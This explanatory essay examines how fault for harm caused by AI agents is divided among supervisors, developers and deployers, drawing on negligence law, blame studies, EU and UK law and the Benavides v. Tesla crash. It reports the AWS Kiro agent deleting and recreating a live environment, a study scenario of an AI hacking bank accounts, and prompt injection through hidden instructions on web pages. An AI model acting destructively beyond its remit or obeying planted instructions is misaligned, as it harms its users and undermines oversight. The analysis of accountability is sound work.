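If attention would not have helped, as with the Therac-25 technicians, the supervisor is not at fault. If it would have helped and most people could have kept it up, the supervisor was careless. Fault is harder to assign when an attentive person would have caught the problem but few people could have stayed attentive for so long. The job then explains most of the failure, and most of the fault probably belongs to whoever designed it. The supervisor may still share the fault if they made things worse, for example by using a phone.

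The second question is what people can do, because a standard based on what they usually do would excuse any bad habit that became common enough. American courts have long treated custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. In 1932 the judge Learned Hand found tugboats unseaworthy for lacking working radios, even though few tugs carried them at the time. By the same reasoning, the 64 percent in Wu and colleagues' survey don't make unread approvals acceptable. Some evidence suggests people can do better. Developers who inspected the changes to their code line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Most practitioners in the other survey said they checked deletion requests more carefully, so someone who approves a deletion unread has probably been less careful than their colleagues.

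### Working out what care was worth

Hand also proposed a formula for negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while the man who was supposed to look after it was ashore. Hand reasoned that a party who skips a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

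The table applies the formula to three approval requests, using invented figures and a supervisor whose time costs $60 an hour.

| Request | P | L | P × L | B, the cost of reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café order above $5,000 | 1 in 200 | $36,000 | $180 | $2 (two minutes) |
| Coding agent runs a routine test | 1 in 20,000 | $1,000 | $0.05 | $0.50 (30 seconds) |
| Coding agent deletes part of a live database | 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 | $500 | $5 (five minutes) |

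On these figures, approving the café order or the deletion without reading it is careless, but approving the routine test that way is not. A setting that approves everything automatically would approve all three, so the assessor should look at the most dangerous request it let through.

The table assumes that reading always catches the mistake. If a tired manager notices only one mistake in four, reading the café order is worth $45 instead of $180, which is still far more than $2. The manager would have to miss about 89 mistakes in every 90 before reading stopped being worthwhile.

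Workload changes who should take the precaution. Suppose the agent sent the manager 300 such orders a day. Reading them all would take ten hours and cost $600, against an expected loss of $54,000, so someone should be checking them. But one manager can't do it in a working day. The company would need to hire more people or block unusual orders automatically, since the manager can't do either.

The formula looks more precise than its inputs usually are. P is usually a guess, and any price put on a death is controversial. American juries normally hear about "reasonable care" rather than the formula. It is still useful because an assessor who applies it has to say what the precaution was and what it would have cost.

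### Whether oversight laws demand the impossible

Htin uses the formula to criticise laws that require a human overseer. In his view, they ensure that a person is present, but not that the person can oversee anything. If a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects tumours from patterns that doctors can't see, a doctor can't check its findings by eye. B "effectively approaches infinity", so the doctor isn't negligent under the formula, even though the doctor's name is on the decision. A regulator that requires such a check is in effect requiring people to fail.

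He would instead require the deployer to design a job that a person can do. A court using a tool that scores defendants might have the judge write down reasons before seeing the score. A lending system could show when a case is unlike anything in its training data. Staff would also practise on examples where the AI is wrong.

The criticism is somewhat unfair to the EU's AI Act, one of his main targets. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to over-reliance and stop the systems. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions cover overseers' knowledge and means to intervene, but they don't limit how many decisions one person may have to check in an hour. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, note that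 meaningful enforcement of the Act has slipped to 2027 and 2028. They also warn that agents can act faster than a human overseer can intercept them, a problem that training cannot fix.

If the doctor could not have caught the error, others may still be at fault, and the assessor should ask why the hospital was relying on the doctor to catch it.

### How observers divide blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) had participants read about a car with a main driver and a backup, either of which could be a person or a machine. In the most important scenario, the main driver stays on course towards a pedestrian, the backup fails to intervene, and the pedestrian dies. In the first study, 786 participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine for blame and causal responsibility on a 100-point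 scale.

The gap arose mainly because participants judged a machine less harshly when it shared control with a person. A machine acting as main driver scored 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was human, even though it did the same thing in both cases. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine.

The effect was much smaller in later studies, at about 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles and only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The 2.6-point gap is weak support for Awad and colleagues' warning that juries may let carmakers off too lightly when both driver and car fail.

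Beckers and colleagues tested whether people consider a driver's ability to respond when they assign responsibility for a crash. Each of their 250 participants read one of five versions of a crash in which a car suddenly prompts its driver to take over and the driver fails to do so. The driver had either been attentive or been distracted for a short or long time, by choice or because their mind wandered. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to respond, but this had no detectable effect on how much responsibility they assigned. A driver whose mind had wandered got about as much blame as one who had chosen to use the car's entertainment system. Participants rated the car's responsibility about 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points lower. Most participants had rarely or never driven such a car, and the researchers didn't tell them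 how supervising affects attention, so better-informed people might judge differently.

More recent results are mixed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) lists several from 2025. One team found that people blamed humans less than autonomous vehicles, another found that people held AI more responsible than humans in everyday collaboration, and a third found that blame was about equal in healthcare.

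Their own five experiments suggest why the results vary. In the first, a user asks an AI to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants gave the AI 78 out of 100 for blame and the user 45. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the AI scored 47 and the user 87. So participants mainly blamed whoever chose the harmful method. But they blamed people more than machines for the same choice. When the AI asked a human to make money and the human chose hacking, the human scored 94, compared with 78 for the AI.

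In another version, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its safety tests. Ratings of the user fell significantly, even though the user had left the AI unsupervised, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. Leaving the developer's decisions out of a report may therefore make the supervisor look worse.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 199 Americans in basic negligence tests and had them divide fault as mock jurors. Thirty-six percent of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. In 73 percent of the judgments that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the user or the victim instead of giving it all to the deployer. Much of this shift came from everyone's share growing in proportion. In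 27 percent, the user or victim received more than a proportional increase.

Unlike Beckers and colleagues' participants, the mock jurors seemed to consider what people could have done. When they ranked one party above another on duty and ability to prevent the harm, they gave the higher-ranked party at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons, compared with about 58 percent if the shares had been shuffled at random. The legal training may have helped. But Nguyen and colleagues combined duty and ability in one ranking, whereas the driver in the earlier study always had the duty to watch. Perhaps people treat a clear duty as enough to assign fault, and stop asking whether anyone could have fulfilled it.

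People can also blame supervisors for staying involved at all. Participants interviewed for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) often faulted the human in a scenario for not understanding the AI's limits, or for not walking away or shutting it down. Some blamed the programmer instead. The scenarios were usually conversations that the person was free to leave, unlike the work of an employee whose job is to approve an agent's requests.

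### Reducing hindsight and outcome bias

Everyone who judges the café manager knows that the order went wrong. Hindsight bias makes that result look more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision look worse because it turned out badly, even if it was reasonable at the time. Htin argues that such bias is both more likely and more damaging with AI, because experts often can't reconstruct why a model failed and courts may rely on the outcome instead.

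In 1995 the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Of those who knew that a flood had happened, most thought the city negligent for not paying. Attempts to counteract the bias made no significant difference. It is therefore safer to keep the outcome from the people judging than to warn them about it:

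1. Someone who knows what happened prepares a file containing only what the supervisor could see at the time, including the screen, the earlier requests and any other work that was waiting.
2. Several people who do the same job go through the whole week's requests at normal speed, without knowing which one went wrong. If they saw only the harmful request, they would guess that there was something wrong with it.
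3. The assessor estimates from past records how often such requests contain a costly mistake, and writes down what a reasonable supervisor would have done, before seeing the evidence about the loss.
4. The assessor answers the four questions about knowledge, time, authority and workload in writing before anyone proposes a percentage, and keeps the supervisor's duty to watch separate from the ability to do so.

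A court can't hide the harm from jurors, because without it there would be no lawsuit. But an expert witness can still run the blind test and report how many of the supervisor's peers caught the mistake. People who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so it is strong evidence in the supervisor's favour if most of them miss the mistake, and weaker evidence against the supervisor if most of them catch it.

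## Judging the companies that built and deployed the system

If most managers in a blind test approve the cartridge order too, the assessor has good reason to examine closely whoever designed the screen and the job. Even if most of them catch the mistake, the manager's carelessness doesn't clear the software firm or the café company. American law judges such companies mainly through product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective, and negligence, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

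### When a design is defective

American courts use two tests for a defective design, and states differ on which one applies. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. This test works well for a car whose brakes fail on a dry road but less well for AI agents, because few people have settled expectations about what an agent should do when a quantity is unclear. Marketing can create some expectations, as when a firm advertises its agent as a replacement for a human buyer and so encourages customers to expect a human buyer's common sense.

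The risk-utility test compares the danger of a design with the cost of making it safer, and the injured person usually has to identify a reasonable alternative. It is close to Hand's formula, applied to a product instead of a person. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software firm's customers place a million orders a year and that 20 of these contain a $36,000 mistake, for a total loss of $720,000. The firm could make the agent ask a question whenever an order is more than five times the customer's usual quantity. If one order in a hundred triggered the question, clerks would answer it 10,000 times a year. At 25 cents of a clerk's time per answer, that would cost $2,500 a year. Engineering might add $50,000, so a design without the question would be hard to defend.

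A system that rarely asks clerks to confirm an order is the better design, because people who answer the same question all day stop reading it. Asking about every order would cost $250,000 in clerks' time, and although the estimated savings are larger than that, many of the mistakes would still get through.

The café company might not be able to bring a product liability claim, because American courts generally don't allow one for a purely financial loss. Courts also haven't settled how far software counts as a product. In the 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app, but not over the ideas its chatbots expressed. An assessor can still use the risk-utility test to judge whether the firm was at fault, whatever the legal form of the claim.

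### Negligence, warnings and foreseeable misuse

A negligence claim depends partly on what the company knew and should have found out. If the software firm saw the agent over-order in its own tests and sold it anyway, the firm was careless. If it never ran such tests, it was probably careless too, since they cost almost nothing.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that a new or obscure path to the harm should not excuse a developer. By that reasoning, the firm can't defend itself by saying that nobody could have foreseen this particular misreading. It needed to predict only that its agent would sometimes get quantities wrong, not that a clerk would write "100 filter cartridges". Yao accepts that courts can treat such failures as foreseeable in general, but points out that this establishes only that the developer owed some duty, not how to divide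 the fault between the developer and everyone else.

A company can also be at fault for failing to warn. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) would require warnings when a model is especially likely to produce false and damaging claims about people. They add that a warning doesn't excuse a careless design. That makes sense in the café case too, because a line in the manual about checking quantities is a poor substitute for an agent that checks them. A missing warning matters only if someone would have acted on it, and a manager who didn't read "$40,000" might also have missed a warning beside it.

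A separate problem is who should receive the warning. American makers of prescription drugs can often meet their duty to warn by telling the doctor instead of the patient. Yao extends this rule to AI systems sold to professionals, so a lawyer or doctor remains responsible for checking the output if the system gives them adequate information about its sources and uncertainty. The software firm could similarly argue that it told the café company how often the agent misread orders, and that the company should have told its managers. The argument is weaker here because a café manager has no professional training in checking an agent's work.

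Developers must also plan for foreseeable misuse, meaning use they didn't intend but should expect. Ayres and Balkin give the example of people using a chatbot to defame others. Wu and colleagues' survey suggests it is just as predictable that people will approve requests without reading them. A firm whose main safeguard is an approval screen therefore has to design it for someone who only glances at it, for instance by showing the usual quantity next to the unusual one.

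### When a human error frees the company

A company accused of bad design will often blame the person who made the last mistake. That person's act frees the company completely if it is a superseding cause, meaning it is so unexpected, or so unrelated to the company's original carelessness, that the company shouldn't have to answer for the result. Ordinary carelessness by someone else only reduces the company's share of the responsibility.

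The assessor can usually decide whether a person's mistake clears the company by asking why the company's conduct was careless. Selling an agent that doesn't query unusual orders is careless because a busy person might miss a wrong order. The manager's failure to read the order before approving it is the very mistake the firm should have worried about, so it doesn't clear the firm. The same reasoning applies to distracted drivers. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury found Tesla partly at fault even though the driver had been reaching for his phone.

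Suppose instead that the manager noticed the 1,000 cartridges and approved them because the supplier had offered a bribe. A question from the agent might still have prevented the loss, but such questions aren't meant to guard against bribery, so the firm would have a strong argument that the manager's dishonesty was a superseding cause.

A company can still be at fault when someone else causes harm deliberately. A hotel that fits broken locks can't escape responsibility by blaming the burglar. Hidden instructions on web pages are a well-known danger for agents, so a developer that did nothing about them would struggle to argue that such an attack was unexpected.

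The harder cases involve a person who knew about the defect and kept using the system. If the agent had confused packs with single items twice that month, and the café company had kept using it without adding checks, some courts might clear the firm of liability. Others would let the jury reduce the firm's share of the fault, which seems better when both the firm and the company could easily have prevented the loss.

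### What the developer owes and what the deployer owes

The developer is responsible for some of these failures and the deployer for others, but the phrase "the AI system failed" doesn't distinguish between them. The table lists what to check for each.

| Party | Duty | What to check in the café case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model behaviour | Whether the agent handles unclear or unusual orders sensibly |
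| Developer | Safe defaults | What the agent may spend if the customer never opens the settings |
| Developer | Warnings | Whether the firm disclosed known errors to the people who needed to know |
| Deployer | Permissions | Why the agent could order goods worth $40,000 from a supplier that refuses returns |
| Deployer | Credentials | Whether the agent had its own limited account or used an employee's full one |
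| Deployer | Backups | Whether the company had a way to undo a mistake, such as a cancellation period |
| Deployer | Training | Whether managers had practised on requests that contained errors |
| Deployer | Staffing | Whether managers had time to read what they approved |

Default settings are often the most disputed issue. The developer chooses them, but the deployer can usually change them. If a deployer raises a low spending limit after a clear warning, it bears most of the fault for the higher limit. If the limit was high by default and hard to find in the settings, the developer bears more of the fault.

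Sometimes one company has all these duties. When models under test entered outside companies' systems in 2026, there was no user to blame.

### The Kiro outage

A dispute about a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, shows what can go wrong when a company puts these duties under one label. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Engineers had been using Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon also sells to customers.

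According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, as they normally would. A senior AWS employee described this outage and another as "small but entirely foreseeable".

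Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false", although a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

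The two accounts of the December outage are more compatible than they sound. The broad permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Amazon is right that any tool with those permissions could have done the damage. But an ordinary tool deletes an environment only when somebody tells it to, so the comparison doesn't rule out the agent's behaviour as a contributing factor. Amazon also hasn't said publicly whether Kiro asked for approval before the deletion. An engineer who approved a clear request to delete the environment would be much more at fault than one who approved a vaguely described repair.

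"User error" also understates Amazon's failures as the deployer. Somebody at Amazon set up a role with too much access, and Amazon let people with that role change a live system without a second check. The engineer may have made a mistake as well. Amazon was the developer, the deployer and the engineer's employer, so the label wouldn't have changed which company a customer could hold responsible, but it did matter for the engineer's reputation and for sales of Kiro.

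If the engineers had worked for an outside company, the label would also have affected how fault was divided. A customer that granted excessive access and switched off Kiro's prompts would bear much of the fault. Amazon's share would be larger if a single vague approval were enough to authorize deleting a live system.

Amazon later required a second person's review for access to live systems. The Decoder argues, fairly, that this fits poorly with the claim of simple user error. The change is weaker evidence that Amazon had been careless, because careful companies also make improvements after an accident. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents a plaintiff from using such improvements to prove negligence or a defect, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them. An investigator can still treat the change as evidence that the safeguard was practical.

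Amazon gave a better description in March 2026, after separate outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that AI was not the cause, and that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". Amazon at least acknowledged both the person's mistake and the missing safeguard. But Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. An investigator would need the earlier draft and the reasons for the edit to determine whether the deletion corrected an error or removed something embarrassing.

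### The Reasonable Agent standard

Several scholars have proposed standards designed for AI agents. Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard first sorts cases into three types by how the person and the agent divided the planning. In tool use, the person controls every step. In joint planning, one of them sets the course and the other carries it out. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao matches each type to an existing area of law.

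| Type | Version of the café case | Closest existing law | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The clerk fills in the item and quantity, and the software submits the form | Ordinary rules on defects and warnings | The developer, if the software was defective |
| Joint planning: the person sets the goal | The clerk asks for 100 cartridges and the agent decides how to buy them | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, if the agent could make risky commitments without confirmation |
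| Joint planning: the agent advises | The agent recommends buying 1,000 cartridges and the clerk orders them | Relying on an expert's advice | The developer if it hid the uncertainty, or the clerk if the clerk ignored clear warnings |
| Autonomous drift | While buying cartridges, the agent also orders an espresso machine | An employee who leaves the job to pursue private business | The developer, under strict liability |

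Under the standard, a developer must build the agent to get confirmation before a high-risk action, show how certain its advice is and where it came from, and check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The developer or deployer must also keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. One advantage of the standard is that a court could check whether these features exist without understanding how a neural network works internally.

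The original cartridge order is joint planning, because buying cartridges served the clerk's goal. The software firm does fairly well on confirmation, since the agent waited for approval and the screen was accurate. But the request went to the manager, who didn't know how many cartridges the cafés needed, rather than to the clerk, who did. A court that only checked for a confirmation step would miss this. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to such steps, and the surveys of software developers suggest that many already have.

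Some of the legal comparisons are also strained. A customer who hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness, but an injured person can sue the contractor. An agent can't be sued, so Yao makes the developer or deployer liable instead, and the comparison doesn't explain why either should be. The boundary of autonomous drift will also cause disputes, because once an agent crosses it, the user is no longer liable and the developer is strictly liable. Suppose the agent had bought 1,000 cartridges to get a bulk discount. The café company would say that saving money was a new aim, and the firm would say that it was just a way of buying cartridges.

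### Objective standards for agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew. In Ayres and Balkin's view, today's AI agents have no intentions in the human sense, so a company could escape these rules by having software do what an employee used to do. They propose judging the people and companies behind the agent by objective standards, such as reasonable care, which don't depend on anyone's state of mind. Where a rule requires intention, they would have courts presume that the agent intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

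Ayres and Balkin's central principle is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. This supports the supplier's claim to its $40,000, because a company must still pay when its human buyer misunderstands a clerk. They cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

The principle is less useful for dividing the $36,000 between the café company and the software firm. One proposal is to judge the firm by the risk-utility test for defective products. The café company could be negligent if it supervised the agent badly or chose an unsuitable one. In the case of the cartridge order, the agent could be defective and the company could also be negligent, and the principle doesn't determine whose failure was worse.

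Ayres and Balkin's proposal would also hold some AI users to a stricter standard than people who do the same thing by hand. For example, American public figures who sue for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Ayres and Balkin say the law protects speakers this way so that fear of lawsuits doesn't silence them, and an AI program has no such fear. But the companies and people who operate the program do fear lawsuits, and some of them might stop publishing useful things. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, instead list factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. Neither proposal would make the system a legal person.

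### Britain's immunity for the person in the driving seat

Each of these standards requires someone to show that a company or its product failed to meet it. Some laws reduce what the injured person has to show, or specify in advance that a company is responsible.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every authorised self-driving vehicle in Britain must have an "authorised self-driving entity" that is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation without having to show that the company was careless.

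Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives itself. This immunity ends if the vehicle signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. That time must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control, and the vehicle must deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. If the vehicle fails to do this and an offence results, the person can keep the immunity. Just after a handover, the driver isn't guilty of an offence that results from something the vehicle did earlier, unless the driver's own conduct after taking over was also careless and contributed.

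The immunity doesn't cover being drunk or unqualified, failing to pay tolls, or tampering with the vehicle so that it drives itself where it shouldn't. It also wouldn't have protected Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe, because the Act treats a vehicle as self-driving only if nobody needs to watch the road.

This part of the Act concerns criminal offences. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers compensation. It makes the insurer pay when a self-driving vehicle causes an accident, even partly, and the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can pay less if the victim was partly at fault, and can recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. Victims therefore don't have to wait while the companies argue about fault.

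The compensation rules have been in force since 2021, but the immunity has not yet taken effect. Rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

### The EU's product liability directive

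The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers software as well as physical goods and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release.

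The café company could not claim under the directive, which protects only natural persons, not companies. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. A better example of a covered loss would be a household agent deleting someone's family photographs while tidying their files.

The owner would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the owner presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs, and presumes that the product was defective if the developer fails to do so. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court must presume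 a defect or causal link that the owner shows is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive treats other people's mistakes differently from the victim's. If a repair technician had carelessly switched off the owner's backups, the developer would still owe the owner full compensation, though national law might let it recover some of the money from the technician. If the owner had done so despite a clear warning, a court could reduce or refuse the compensation. The developer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the owner, which is very different from the café company's position.

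Under the directive, a developer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Developers of AI agents will probably try this defence often, since agents' behaviour is hard to predict. The defence should fail if ordinary testing would have revealed the general weakness, even if the particular mistake was surprising.

### No-fault compensation

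A no-fault scheme goes further and pays injured people from a fund or an insurance policy without deciding whether anyone was careless or any product defective. New Zealand has compensated most accidental injuries this way since 1974. The case for doing the same with AI agents is strongest when several companies contributed and nobody can reconstruct what happened. An injured person could otherwise spend years suing a developer, a deployer and a model maker, and then find that the one at fault is bankrupt. The European Union's directive lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, when no liable company exists or can pay.

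The main objection is that such a scheme weakens deterrence. If a fund pays for every wrongly deleted photograph, a developer saves money by leaving out the confirmation step and lets everyone else share the cost. Yao similarly argues that insurance settles who pays but encourages carelessness unless the premium depends on the company's safeguards.

The evidence from car insurance is mixed. Several American states replaced some lawsuits between drivers with no-fault insurance. In 2001, the economist J. David Cummins and colleagues linked these laws to more fatal accidents, while David Loughran of the research organisation RAND found no such effect in the same year. The effect on software companies could be larger, because drivers have their own safety to protect and a company doesn't face the same danger from its product.

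The objection is weaker against strict liability, because a company that must pay for the harm it causes still saves money by preventing it. A fund can keep some of that incentive by charging higher fees to companies with more incidents, or by paying the victim first and then recovering the money from whoever was careless. Britain's insurers can already recover money this way after a self-driving crash. Setting higher fees requires only a record of which products were involved, but recovering the money still requires deciding who was at fault, and for how much.

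## Turning findings into percentages of fault

The findings in the café case are that the software firm built no check for unusual orders, that the manager approved a $40,000 request after four seconds, and that the company never measured whether its managers read what they approved. Dividing the $36,000 requires turning these failures into percentages of fault. The law gives little guidance on choosing the percentages, but it has detailed rules about their consequences.

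### From all or nothing to shares

For a long time, common-law courts did not divide fault into percentages. In *Butterfield v. Forrester*, an English case of 1809, a man rode fast through Derby at dusk and hit a pole that somebody had left across part of the road. He lost his claim because a rider taking ordinary care would have seen the pole. Such cases led to the rule of contributory negligence, under which injured people recovered nothing if their own carelessness had helped cause the harm, however slightly.

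California abandoned that rule in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975). Nga Li had turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic, and a taxi that came through a yellow light too fast hit the back of her car. The trial judge found both drivers careless, so Li got nothing. The state's supreme court replaced the rule with comparative negligence, which reduces an injured person's damages in proportion to their share of the fault. Nearly every state has made the same change, although Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still apply the old rule.

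The court chose the "pure" form, under which someone who was 90 percent at fault still recovers 10 percent of their damages. Most states use a "modified" form with a cut-off. In some of those states, an injured person who was 50 percent or more at fault recovers nothing, while in others this applies only to someone who was more than 50 percent at fault. The California court rejected a cut-off because it would only move the "lottery aspect" of the old rule elsewhere.

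### What the factfinder weighs

The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, decides the percentages of fault. Many courts follow the summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 8 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) lists two factors to weigh. The first is the nature of the risky conduct, including how far it fell below the required standard and whether the person knew of the danger, was indifferent to it or meant to cause harm. The second is the strength of the causal link between the conduct and the harm. The link is stronger if the conduct led directly to the harm, and if the harm was the kind that made the conduct risky.

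A software firm that saw its agent over-order in testing would therefore deserve a larger share of fault than one that never ran the test, even though the same cartridges would have arrived either way. Formulas such as the degree of responsibility and Shapley values can help assess the causal link, but they don't measure how badly anyone behaved.

Under a similar rule in Washington state's statute on fault, RCW 4.22.015, anyone comparing fault must consider both the nature of the parties' conduct and the extent of its causal relation to the damages. British Columbia's Negligence Act instead divides liability by the degree to which each person was at fault, and in *Cempel v. Harrison Hot Springs Hotel* (1997) the province's Court of Appeal held that this means blameworthiness. Causation determines whether a person bears a share of the liability, but not the size of that share.

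The difference could matter a good deal for AI agents. Suppose a developer knows for a year that its agent sometimes sends files to the wrong people and does nothing about it. An employee who normally checks every address is momentarily distracted and misses one, and the agent sends a customer's medical records to the wrong person. The employee's lapse came just before the harm, but the developer behaved much worse. A court in British Columbia would have good reason to put nearly all the fault on the developer. A jury in Washington could assign more of it to the employee, whose employer would normally have to pay that share. Neither jurisdiction has a rule for converting the developer's year of inaction into a percentage of fault.

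The percentages also depend on who can be assigned a share. Florida, like many states, lets jurors assign fault to someone who is not a defendant, such as a person who has already settled. A defendant who pays only its own share therefore has an incentive to blame someone outside the case. If a jury assigned 40 percent of the fault to an unknown hacker, the injured person might never recover that 40 percent of the damages.

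### Who pays once the shares are fixed

Suppose an agent causes $100,000 of damage, and a jury puts 30 percent of the fault on the developer, 50 percent on the deployer and 20 percent on the injured person. The injured person can recover at most $80,000. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can demand the whole $80,000 from either company, which can then seek repayment from the other.

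The choice affects the final bill only if one of the companies can't pay. When the developer is insolvent, some states use a compromise called reallocation, which divides the developer's unpaid $30,000 between the deployer and the injured person in proportion to their shares of fault, here five to two.

In the last two rows of the table, the injured person's share rises to 55 percent, with 15 percent for the developer and 30 percent for the deployer.

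| Situation | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Injured person bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $30,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several liability, after repayment | $30,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Several liability, developer insolvent | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several liability, developer insolvent | $0 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Reallocation, developer insolvent | $0 | $71,429 | $28,571 |
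| Injured person 55% at fault, pure form | $15,000 | $30,000 | $55,000 |
| Injured person 55% at fault, modified form | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

The deployer chose the developer and could have insisted that it carry insurance, while the injured person usually had no say in either. This is a reason to accept joint and several liability, even though it looks harsh to make the deployer pay 80 percent of the damages for 50 percent of the fault. Many states mix the rules. California, for example, keeps joint liability for economic losses such as medical bills but makes liability several for pain and suffering.

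Under the modified form, one percentage point of fault can determine whether the injured person recovers anything. If the bar applies only above 50 percent, raising their share of fault from 50 to 51 percent on a $100,000 loss costs them $50,000, compared with $1,000 under the pure form.

### The crash in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known test of these rules on an automated system is *Benavides v. Tesla*. Insurance Journal reports that the case led to the first federal jury verdict over a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

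After dark on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, near the end of a trip of about 100 miles from work to his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. Autopilot kept steering, and the dashboard displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake. McGee was trying to book a flight with an airline by phone when he dropped the phone and reached down for it.

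The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side, pushing it into the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). It sounded no alarm about them and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot gave up control 1.65 seconds before the collision, giving only a visual alert.

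McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds' travel at 62 mph. He also accepted that stopping at signs was his job, not the car's. But he testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. Tesla called these lockouts "strikeouts". McGee often ended one by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive, then carried on. One strikeout came on the same trip as the crash, and he was one warning away from another when he hit the Tahoe. Tesla had recorded all this but had not seriously restricted his use of the system.

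### The dispute over the crash data

The car had sent Tesla a file containing some of this evidence within minutes of the collision, but Tesla told the plaintiffs that it couldn't find the data. A specialist working with the plaintiffs eventually recovered it from the car's own computer.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom rejected the argument that Tesla had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. When Tesla later asked her to overturn the verdict, it emphasised that ruling and complained that she had still let jurors hear what it called a "false narrative" of a cover-up (Tesla, 2025). In October 2025, after the verdict, she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

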